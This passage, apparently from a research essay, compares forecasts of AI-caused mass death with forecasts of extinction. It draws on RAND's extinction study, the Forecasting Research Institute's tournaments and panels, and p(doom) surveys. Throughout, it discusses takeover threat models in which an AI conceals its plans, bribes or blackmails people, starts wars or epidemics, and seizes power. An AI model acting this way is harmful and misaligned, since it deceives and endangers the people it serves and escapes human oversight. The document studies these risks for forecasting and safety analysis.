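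The amount of soot is uncertain too. Researchers broadly agree that a large amount in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet, but disagree about whether city fires would lift that much soot so high. Ross (2025) writes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that scientists at universities and civilian agencies generally expect severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons generally don't. He thinks the laboratories' interests have influenced their judgement, though he accepts that there is real uncertainty. A United Nations panel is due to report on the question in 2027.

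The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress ordered, doesn't settle the dispute. The committee did no modelling of its own and excluded radioactive fallout. It found that many earlier studies had assumed unrealistically large wars, and that countries would be more likely to use about half of their arsenals than all of them. Its scenario for a large war has 2,000 warheads, compared with 4,400 in the deadliest case Xia and colleagues modelled.

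Greenblatt's 25% is therefore well below what the worst case in the famine research implies, but it could be a reasonable average if some wars are smaller, produce less soot or find people better prepared. The commenter conceded too quickly. Greenblatt also points out that the cold would arrive during an AI takeoff, with unclear effects on the number of deaths. Advanced industry might produce food without sunlight, if whoever controlled it wanted to feed people. A war that killed most people without leading to an AI takeover would count toward Christiano's 9%.

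### RAND's study of extinction

RAND, an American research institute, published a study in 2025 of whether AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led it, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They tried to disprove this by examining three ways an AI might cause extinction: nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the planet. They did not consider whether an AI would attempt any of these.

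The RAND researchers found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would probably survive. The researchers couldn't rule out extinction by disease, but isolated communities would probably escape unless the AI also went after them. Global heating was the most serious challenge to their hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap much more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the RAND report calls this "a true extinction threat" but says it is unclear what AI would contribute.

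Vermeer's team concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible, and that none of their three scenarios could cause it by accident. An AI would need to have extinction as its goal, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its plan, and keep operating after its human maintainers had died. The team gave no probability, and Vermeer doubts that such numbers help policymakers.

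The Existential Risk Observatory objected that a superintelligence needn't limit itself to three methods people have already thought of. It also argued that RAND had studied the wrong order of events, because an AI could first take control with few deaths and then kill everyone by any method and at any speed. A reader replied that wiping people out with nuclear weapons would be no easier after humans lost control. The Observatory answered that a ruler can order one part of the population to kill another, and that an AI secure in power would have no reason to hurry.

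The Observatory is right that a takeover would remove most of the obstacles RAND identified. An AI with complete control wouldn't need to hide its factories or persuade anyone to help. RAND's claim that extinction requires intent is also weaker in that case, since industrial expansion could kill everyone as a side effect. RAND considered heating the planet as a secret weapon, but AIs that already held power could do it openly and without intending to kill anyone.

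### Killing most people and killing everyone

Mass death is much easier to cause than extinction. A disease would cause mass death if it killed just over half of all people. One that killed 99.99% would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. *Extinction of the human species* points out that to cause extinction, a catastrophe has to eliminate virtually everyone across the wide range of environments where people live.

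The chance of extinction depends heavily on the number of separate communities that survive. Suppose a disaster kills nearly everyone in the connected world but leaves 100 isolated groups, each with an independent 5% chance of lasting. The chance that all of them die out is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If an AI hunts the survivors and cuts each group's chance to 0.1%, the chance of extinction rises to about 90%. These numbers are invented, and real groups' chances wouldn't be fully independent, but in both cases most of humanity dies whether or not any group survives.

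Several of RAND's four requirements therefore don't apply to mass death. Nobody has to want humanity extinct, since governments could fight a ruinous war for ordinary reasons. An AI that started such a war wouldn't have to outlive its maintainers, and nobody would have to reach the last isolated communities. RAND's doubts about extinction give little reason to lower an estimate of the chance that most people die, but they do suggest that this chance should be well above the chance of extinction when the deaths come from a war or an epidemic. Greenblatt's figures for the struggle for power have such a gap, with an average toll of 25% and a 5% chance of extinction.

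None of this evidence can show whether AIs would try to kill people or let them die. Famine models can estimate how many people would starve after a war, but they can't predict whether an AI would start the war or feed the survivors. The physical difficulty of killing people also matters much less once AIs hold complete power, because the death toll then depends mainly on what the AIs want.

The physical limits matter more in a gradual takeoff, while AIs are still fairly weak. An AI might be able to start a war or an epidemic years before robots could run its power stations and repair its computers. During those years it could kill most of humanity but would struggle to kill everyone. Governments could use the same years to stockpile food, watch for new diseases and reduce the number of warheads.

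## Structured forecasting exercises that asked about mass death

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked forecasters in 2022, 2023 and 2026 how likely AI is to cause mass death. Most of the questions had a fixed threshold and deadline, so the answers are easier to interpret than many personal estimates. But the questions covered several different events, and none of them isolated a gradual takeoff.

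### The 2022 tournament

FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 forecasters were superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions, and experts on threats to humanity. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they forecast and debated in four stages, with incentives for both accurate predictions and persuasive explanations.

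Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, explained in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that they asked about two outcomes for each threat: human extinction, and the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the medians for AI:

| Outcome caused by AI by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
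|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of people die within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

Unless the deaths took many years, the chance that AI kills more than half of humanity must lie between the figures in the two rows, which is 3–12% for the experts and about 0.4–2% for the superforecasters (derived).

The experts were also more pessimistic about nuclear weapons and diseases, but the gap was much larger for AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's views much in four months of debate. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters hadn't spent long enough on the arguments about AI, or had heard them from the wrong experts. FRI therefore ran a second study with fewer people and more time.

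### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. They recruited 11 sceptics and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected each of them to give a figure above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended some of this group.

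The participants argued on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each also had a call with someone from the other group, in which the two tried to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below 1 million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. AI would count as the cause if more than 80% of a panel believed the catastrophe wouldn't have happened without AI developments after 2022. A war fought with AI-designed weapons could therefore count even if every AI had followed orders.

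The researchers also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100.

| Outcome caused by AI by 2100 | Concerned median | Sceptic median | Ratio (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe, initial forecast | 25% | 0.10% | 250 |
| Existential catastrophe, final forecast | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
| Over 60% of people die within five years | 32% | 1% | 32 |

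The groups barely converged. At the end, the highest forecast among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%. Six concerned participants had lowered their forecasts, but three of them cited the political response to AI. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and governments were starting to pay attention.

One of the six lowered their estimate of the chance of extinction from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to worlds in which AI takes over without soon killing everyone, which they gave a 10% chance. If all of the 55% came from takeovers, their estimates imply that a takeover had about an 85% chance of causing extinction (derived), compared with Greenblatt's 25%.

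On the question about 60% of people dying, the concerned group's median is 32 times the sceptics', compared with 167 times on existential catastrophe. The difference in percentage points is larger, though, at 31 instead of about 20. The sceptics thought mass death was about eight times as likely as existential catastrophe, while the concerned group thought it was only 1.6 times as likely.

This fits what participants wrote under their assigned aliases. Gus, a sceptic, thought an all-out nuclear war was highly likely to kill 60% of people but unlikely to kill 99.99%. Riley, from the concerned group, thought an AI misaligned enough to kill 60% of people probably wouldn't care about the rest. It might kill them for their resources, to stop them resisting, or as a side effect of its building projects.

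So the difficulty of killing the last survivors explains part of the original gap, but the sceptics still thought there was only a 1% chance that AI would kill most people this century.

Even that 1% includes disasters other than AI takeover. Blake, a sceptic who gave 1.5%, counted terrorists using AI to make a virus, and AI upsetting the balance of power and leading to nuclear war. He expected AI to be so widespread by then that almost any disaster on this scale, except an asteroid strike, would involve it. Much of Blake's 1.5% may therefore be more comparable to Christiano's 9% for deaths without a takeover than to Christiano's 11% for deaths from one.

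### Outcomes before 2100 and over a thousand years

One participant suggested a broader survey of how AI might turn out. The researchers asked everyone for the probability of several outcomes by 2100, which they worded so that no two could both happen. The six worst were:

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| People deliberately use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
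| AI causes extinction intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction without anyone intending it | 3% | 0.01% |
| AI, or people using it, cause the population to fall below half its 2023 level, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
| Most people survive, but misuse of AI makes life very bad | 2% | 4% |
| Most people survive, but AI itself makes life very bad | 1% | 2.5% |

"Very bad" meant that people in the median country rated their lives below 4 out of 10. The rating for 2020–2022 was about 5.7.

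The 5% and 1% estimates for a population below half exclude extinction, so they don't cover all mass death. Adding the extinction estimates gives 20.5% for the concerned group and just over 1% for the sceptics. But the concerned group had given 32% for a stricter outcome, over 60% of people dying within five years. This is possible because medians of separate answers don't have to add up. If three people each gave 30% to a different disaster and 0% to the other two, the median for every disaster would be zero, even though each person put the chance of some disaster at 30%. The 32% is a better guide to the concerned group's view of mass death because it comes from a single question.

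The researchers then asked when at least one of the six outcomes would occur:

| Period | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

Over the full thousand years, the chance of a bad outcome is therefore 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. These totals are close, but they are weak evidence that the groups agree about mass death. Before 2100, most of the danger in the sceptics' separate medians comes from futures where people survive but live badly (6.5 points), and only about 1 point comes from mass death or extinction. In the concerned group's medians, most of it comes from extinction. The thousand-year figures don't show whether the sceptics expected later disasters to be deadlier.

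The groups also disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future and have at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom answered "never". Some participants didn't think displacement would necessarily be bad, so these dates aren't forecasts of a hostile takeover.

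The sceptics put the chance of mass death at 1% even though they gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. They expected AI to take centuries after that to become dominant, much longer than the gradual takeoffs Christiano has in mind. Their 1% is therefore largely a forecast for worlds where no such takeoff occurs before 2100, and could understate the danger they would see if one did.

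#### What fast growth would change

The question closest to a gradual takeoff was about economic growth. The researchers asked whether world output would grow by more than 15% in any year by 2070, and how such growth would change the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100. This threshold is a little below the 19% annual growth implied by output doubling in four years, but growth had to exceed it in only one year. The concerned group's median probability of such growth was 43%, and the sceptics' was 2%.

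Ten of the 22 participants thought rapid growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no effect. Even people in the same group disagreed sharply. Vincent put the risk at 60% with rapid growth and 14% without it, reasoning that AI that could transform the economy would probably also be able to destroy the world. Stella put it at 1% with rapid growth and 20% without.

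Stella's answer depends on the wording of the question, which excluded output from AI outside human control. Growth of 15% would mean that people had kept control of very capable systems for at least a while. For a catastrophe to follow, they would have to lose control of later systems despite help from the earlier ones, or use the systems against each other. This is a good reason to expect some protection from a gradual takeoff, but 1% seems too low. Control can fail as systems improve, and Christiano's scenario of gradual failure begins with AI that makes people richer.

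Five sceptics thought rapid growth would raise the risk, two thought it would lower it, and four saw no effect. The changes could be small in absolute terms. Ash, one of the two sceptics for whom the question mattered most, went from 0.1% to 0.5%. The sceptics' low forecasts therefore don't come only from doubting that rapid growth will happen.

### Deaths spread over decades

A five-year window excludes deaths spread over a longer period, which become more important if AI transforms the world gradually. To kill 60% of people in five years, a disaster has to kill about 17% of those still alive each year. If food shortages instead killed 10% of the remaining population each year, 88% of people would be dead after 20 years. But only 41% of those alive at the start of any five-year period would have died by its end, so the question would not count this disaster.

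The tournament's lower threshold, 10% of people dying within five years, can also miss mass death. If AI-run industry killed 2% of people each year, over half of humanity would be dead after 35 years, but fewer than 10% would die in any five-year period. These calculations ignore births and deaths from other causes.

A gradual takeoff can also lead to rapid mass death. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, people starve within a few years once the world abandons farming, and a war during takeoff could meet either threshold. The five-year window is more likely to exclude deaths from the kind of scarcity Duvenaud describes, in which land and energy slowly become too expensive for people.

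Blake asked why an AI that could live indefinitely would hurry to kill people when it might sterilise them gradually instead. James, another sceptic, thought AI would take a long time to become superintelligent, then to become misaligned, and then to kill everyone. He said he would see the risk very differently if the question covered the next few centuries.

The survey question about the population falling below half had no five-year window, so it could include a slow decline. The sceptics gave it 1% as well, which suggests that they saw little added risk from slow deaths before 2100. But the question also excluded extinction and counted declines caused by fewer births, so the answer doesn't isolate the effect of removing the window.

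### Greenblatt's objection to the definition

In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, Ryan Greenblatt objected to the study's definition of existential catastrophe. He thought it covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI takeover. By default, he expected an enormous economic boom and thought whoever was in power would keep some people alive, so neither world output nor the human population would fall low enough to meet the definition.

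In one of his examples, AIs kill billions of people while taking over, then give the survivors perhaps a billionth of all resources. In another, AIs win legal rights, compete peacefully and end up with most of the world's wealth and power without killing anyone. In a third, AIs kill nearly everyone but freeze some people, and later decide to restore a human population.

The definition's population limit of one million people is about one in 8,000 of those now alive. A takeover that killed 99.9% of humanity would leave 8 million survivors, so it wouldn't meet the definition if AI-run factories kept output high.

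FRI replied that it had first wanted a definition closer to the philosopher Toby Ord's, which includes any destruction of humanity's long-term potential. But it had struggled to find good criteria for deciding whether a permanent dystopia had begun, and its concerned advisers thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk. It also pointed out that the groups' forecasts had differed widely on the question about 60% of people dying.

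The reply answers part of the objection, since the 60% question would include Greenblatt's violent takeover if enough people died within five years, but it doesn't cover peaceful takeovers. FRI accepted that its question about AI displacing humans was a poor substitute, because it would count a world in which people chose to follow good advice from AI. Greenblatt suggested asking whether the AIs in control could easily kill or torture people if they wanted to, and FRI said it would consider his ideas for later studies.

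The disagreement is also about what AIs would do. The concerned participants gave a 20% probability to outcomes that meet FRI's narrow definition. Unless they thought the total danger was very high, most of them can't have shared Greenblatt's view that this definition covers only a quarter of it. Greenblatt expects many more survivors than they do, but he said his probabilities for extremely bad outcomes were otherwise similar to theirs.

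### Why the two groups disagreed

In a survey at the end, each group could describe the other group's best arguments much as its own members did, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason they disagreed.

The sceptics argued that killing everyone would be difficult because some people live in remote places. One noted that about three-quarters of people in Papua New Guinea live by subsistence in the countryside, so if only they survived, more than 7 million people would remain. Concerned participants replied that an AI could first reshape the world so that fewer people lived out of reach, or find methods that humans can't imagine. Like RAND's findings, the sceptics' argument is a reason to doubt extinction but not mass death.

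#### How quickly AI would spread

The sceptics' doubts about speed also apply to mass death. They expected a long tail of tasks that only people could do, as has happened with self-driving cars, and thought robots would improve more slowly than software. Their median estimate of the chance that society would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely was about 20%, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

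Concerned participants expected AI to speed up its own development. They also thought it could act through computer systems, or bribe and blackmail people, before it had good robots. Kim, a sceptic, replied that earlier technologies had helped to improve themselves without causing explosive progress. For example, trucks carry truck parts, and computers help people design better chips. Xander answered that AI could remove the shortage of researchers that limits progress, because companies could copy digital workers cheaply. Dean, another sceptic, pointed out that those workers would need data centres and chip factories, which take years to build.

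Dean's objection is a good argument against a takeoff lasting months, but a much weaker one against a takeoff lasting ten years. Someone could therefore accept it and still expect a gradual takeoff well before 2100.

#### What AIs would want

The sceptics thought that very few of the goals an AI might have would require killing people, and that AI might pick up human values because it learns from human data. Gus gave about a 15% chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction, but only a 0.5% chance of existential catastrophe. Most of the difference must come from his doubts that such an AI would arrive in time and be able to succeed.

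Blake compared people to cockroaches, which humans kill at home but nobody tries to wipe out everywhere. This is a reasonable reply to fears of deliberate extermination, but the concerned group was at least as worried about AIs using the land, energy and materials that people need. Humans have driven many species extinct without wanting them dead. After looking at this history, one concerned participant lowered their forecast from 22.9% to 17.5% because early humans' effect on other human species seemed less bleak than they had thought.

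#### Whether society would respond in time

James compared society to an immune system that would react to the first harmful AIs. He also described a warning paradox, in which predictions of disaster lead people to take precautions that make disaster less likely. Riley replied that regulation usually comes years after the first problems, and that governments have failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons or deal properly with climate change. A company might accept a small chance of causing a catastrophe if it had a larger chance of becoming very rich.

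A gradual takeoff strengthens James's case because people would have more time to react to early failures. Stella, who was in the concerned group, suggested another reason for hope when listing the sceptics' best arguments. If AI improved smoothly, many systems of similar ability would exist at once, and some would have an interest in stopping any one from seizing power. Greenblatt worries that rivals would attack early or race to expand. Stella's argument mainly implies that a takeover is less likely, and his mainly implies that more people would die if one happened, so both could be right.

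#### How far to trust a long argument

The groups also disagreed about whether to treat safety or catastrophe as the default, as Carlsmith and Lifland had. Teshi, a member of the concerned group, called the sceptics' reasoning "default-success" and the concerned group's "default-failure".

Blake thought the world was too complex to unfold as theories about AI predicted, and mentioned earlier fears about overpopulation and the Y2K computer bug. Wesley, who was in the concerned group, asked him why, if the future was so hard to predict, people would end up fine in nearly all of the outcomes nobody had foreseen. They didn't resolve this question, which is the hardest part of the disagreement to settle with evidence because each person's answer determines their starting estimate, before they consider anything specific about AI.

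In comments on FRI's summary, one superforecaster argued that if a complicated argument fails to persuade careful people after many hours, others shouldn't trust it much. Another commenter objected that FRI had chosen the unpersuaded people because they were sceptical. A third thought the concerned group needed longer arguments simply because it was predicting a break with history.

FRI recruited both groups for their disagreement, so the 32% and 1% figures don't represent the views of typical experts and superforecasters on mass death. The 2022 tournament is a better guide to those views, although its participants weren't a random sample either.

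### The 2026 expert panel

FRI has since started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey. In its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, FRI asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about disasters caused by AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) counts a disaster as a global catastrophe if it kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years, measured against the number living when the five years began. The median expert's probability that AI would directly cause one depended heavily on how quickly AI improved by 2030:

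| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 if AI progress was rapid. FRI also calculated the share of total risk that each expert attributed to AI. The median share was 67% in the rapid scenario and roughly 30% in the slow one. Some forecasters put AI's share higher because they expected AI to contribute to almost every kind of disaster, much as Blake had in 2023. Others thought wars and other dangers would remain substantial threats without AI.

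Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress was more dangerous because society would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one killed a tenth of humanity. They did expect smaller disasters. The median probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Superforecasters thought such an event more likely than experts did, although in the tournament they gave lower probabilities than experts for catastrophe and extinction.

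The wording can make an even larger difference. The University of Queensland (2026) reported that experts considered 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe if nobody acted to reduce risk over the next five years. It defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, and the other two outcomes needn't kill anyone, so these results can't be used as estimates of mass death.

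FRI's scenarios describe how capable AI is by 2030, so "slow progress" does not mean a gradual takeoff. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, and a takeoff of any speed could follow. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. It could then become far more capable within months or over another ten years, and the slower path would be a gradual takeoff.

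The 10% for the rapid scenario averages over sudden and gradual takeoffs. An expert who gave that figure and thought sudden takeoffs were at least as deadly as gradual ones would put the chance of such a catastrophe after a gradual takeoff at no more than 10%. The chance that more than half of humanity dies within five years would be lower still, since the question's threshold is only a tenth. Neither limit covers a takeoff that kills people too slowly to reach that threshold in any five-year period.

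## Surveys and public "p(doom)" figures that merge death with loss of control

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its 2026 panel about a fixed share of humanity dying. But many other surveys combine extinction and permanent disempowerment in one question, so someone who expects everyone to die can give the same answer as someone who expects everyone to survive but permanently lose control to AI. Company leaders and scientists often combine the two in their public estimates, and journalists then report these estimates as the chance that AI kills everyone.

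### The 2026 Summit survey

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for people who lead work on threats to humanity's future. In February 2026, before that year's meeting, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine of them let the organisers publish their answers. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range from 5% to 95%. In the discussion of these results, Buck Shlegeris gave a 35% probability of an AI takeover within ten years, which is above the survey's median even though it covers one cause and a much shorter period.

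The respondents' written comments show that they weren't all estimating the same thing. One put extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they didn't think would necessarily make the future bad. Another thought full extinction was fairly hard to cause and put most of their probability on the after-effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilization collapsed. The question didn't mention AI, so respondents could count such a war even if AI had little to do with it.

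Two respondents gave "disempowerment" a narrow meaning. One wouldn't count a future in which humans' considered preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone. The other counted only futures that preserved few or none of our values, which excluded a deliberate handover to AI successors that kept many of those values. Both might therefore exclude a future with no biological humans, which a literal reader would call extinction. Another respondent thought extinction was quite likely if people gave up control, so the two halves of the question were nearly the same for that person.

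The organisers didn't say whether a permanent human dictatorship would count. In that case, almost everyone would have lost power, but to other people rather than to AI. Many attendees had this danger in mind, since 43 of the 59 wanted the field to put more resources into preventing people from using AI to seize power.

One critic said that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with one cluster of ideas, which he guessed made up about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. He said the organisers then gave attendees memos by central members of that cluster to read before polling them, and presented the results as the views of the field's leaders. The organisers accepted that the event selected for concern about existential risk, but replied that they had soon begun ranking the memos by attendees' votes, that many people had probably answered before reading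 any, and that their report described a wide range of views.

The reply works fairly well for the memos, which mostly relate to how attendees would spend money. But selection matters more for the 25%, because people who think AI is unlikely to cause a disaster rarely become leaders in preventing one. The figure reflects the views of specialists who were already worried. The organisers asked when AI would be able to automate over 90% of jobs (the median answer was 2033), but not how long it would then take to become far more capable, so the figure also provides no information about takeoff speed.

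### What a 25% answer could mean

Suppose that three people, Carla, Dev and Elena, all answer 25% to the Summit question. Their reasons, invented here, are quite different:

| Outcome before 2100 | Carla | Dev | Elena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| Humans permanently lose control and most people die | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| Humans permanently lose control and most people live | 24% | 1% | 5% |
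| **Answer to the survey** | **25%** | **25%** | **25%** |
| Most people die, but the survivors keep control | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| **Chance that most people die** | **1%** | **24%** | **29%** |

Carla gives mass death almost no chance, while nearly all of Dev's 25% comes from mass death. Elena thinks mass death is more likely than her answer, because a war that kills most people but leaves the survivors governing themselves counts as neither extinction nor permanent disempowerment. A merged figure is therefore an upper limit on the chance of extinction, but the chance of mass death can be higher or lower than that figure.

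Using someone else's ratio to estimate how much of the 25% involves most people dying would combine the respondents' view of how likely people are to lose control with that person's view of what happens next. Christiano's 2023 figures, for example, imply that half of takeovers kill most people, which would halve the 25%. But his ratio is for takeovers, and some respondents may have been thinking of a peaceful loss of influence, which should kill fewer people.

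The same problem remains when a survey asks about causes. In a survey published in 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked AI risk researchers how they would divide the probability of existential catastrophe from AI among sudden takeover, gradual failure, war and misuse. The researchers disagreed considerably about which was most likely. Even if they had agreed, their answers wouldn't have shown how many people would die, because gradual failure includes both Christiano's "whimper", which might kill nobody, and a famine caused by machines taking over farmland, which might kill nearly everyone.

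Somebody deciding how much effort to put into preventing irreversible disasters may reasonably want the combined probability, and may not care much how it divides between death and loss of control. But the combined figure is misleading when people use it to answer a question about deaths.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The most widely reported merged figure comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. In October 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. They randomly assigned each respondent one of three similar questions about extinction to test how much the wording mattered. Nearly everyone also answered a broader question, which assumed that machines would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

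| What the researchers estimated | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcomes | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause the same outcomes within 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| The long-run impact of such machines is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | 38% |

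The second result looks odd because the median for losing control of AI is twice the median for all the ways AI advances could cause a disaster. Loss of control is only one of those ways, so nobody should consider it more likely than all of them together. But different people answered the two questions, and their answers differed less than the medians suggest. The share who gave 10% or higher was only four percentage points larger for the loss-of-control question, but this took it just past half. Since people tend to answer in round numbers, the median jumped from 5% to 10%.

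None of the four questions separates death from disempowerment. Grace and colleagues noticed that answers to the broad question were close to those for the other three, and suggested that most of the "extremely bad" outcomes people imagined involved extinction or something similarly permanent. They may well be right, but we still can't tell how many involved extinction. "Extremely bad" could also include a disaster that killed most people but left the survivors free to recover, which the first three questions leave out.

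News reports quickly dropped the distinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines from January 2024 that gave the result as a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Specialists make the same mistake. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that people define "doom" in different ways, but it also calls the 14.4% mean for the hundred-year question "extinction risk".

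#### The newer round

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. It invited 19,874 researchers and analysed answers from 1,580, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. The median answer to the general question rose from 5% to 10%, and the mean from 16.2% to 18.3%.

The doubling of the median again exaggerates the change in opinion. Across the three extinction questions combined, about 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% in 2023 (derived), compared with 51% a year later. Opinion had shifted somewhat towards concern, which was enough to move the median from one round number to the next.

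Researchers still disagreed widely. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives a median of 10% for extinction or extreme disempowerment, with a quarter of respondents at 1% or lower and a quarter at 25% or higher. The survey probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the journals and conferences where AI Impacts found respondents. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published, so they predate the events that alarmed many researchers in 2026.

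#### What the researchers expected of takeoff

The 2023 respondents answered separate questions about takeoff speed. Their median estimate was a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of being able to do every task, and a 60% chance that it would be within 30 years. The median respondent thus gave about a 50% chance to a takeoff lasting between two and 30 years, and thought a sudden one unlikely.

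These median answers imply a rough upper limit. If a respondent gave all of them, was sure that AI would eventually be able to do every task, and put extinction or disempowerment at 5%, the probability of either outcome given a takeoff of two to 30 years could be at most 10% (5% divided by 50%, derived), even if every such disaster happened in a takeoff of that length. There may be no respondent who held all these views, and the 10% still merges death with loss of control. But the calculation does suggest that the survey's figures are mostly about gradual takeoffs or futures without a takeoff, whereas public discussion often connects them with a sudden one.

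#### The same question put to other groups

Before the talks began at a Harvard event on AI risk, the audience answered an adapted version of the question that researchers had answered in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2%. The audience had chosen to attend, the wording was slightly different, and more than two years had passed, so we can't tell how much of the gap reflects a real difference of opinion. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about extinction "or a comparable permanent and serious loss of human control" before 2050. Three mathematics professors gave 60–80%, while others thought the risk was low or refused to guess, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

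For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the original question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% among the human researchers in 2023. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, so the models are probably repeating what people have published. Someone who asks a chatbot for the risk may therefore get a figure that merges death with loss of control and leaves out most of the disagreement among researchers.

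### The September 2026 argument over "p(doom)"

People who work on AI call their personal estimate of the chance of disaster "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom". They define doom differently, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains.

The term reached a much larger audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI, and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his post, which says that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He gave no probability. Evan Hubinger, still at Anthropic, supported him and put his own estimate of the probability of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%.

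The L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate correctly, but the summary above it says researchers give more than a 10% chance that AI could wipe out humanity "this decade". This combines Hubinger's probability with Coxon's deadline, shortening Hubinger's period from ten years to about four.

Journalists also collected older estimates to show that Hubinger wasn't alone. Going back to the speakers' own words shows that only some of them were talking about death:

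| Speaker | Probability | Outcome the speaker named | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | "we all die" | None |
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | Human extinction | Ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" | None |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | "it turns out catastrophic" | None |
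| Paul Christiano | 15% | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | Three years |

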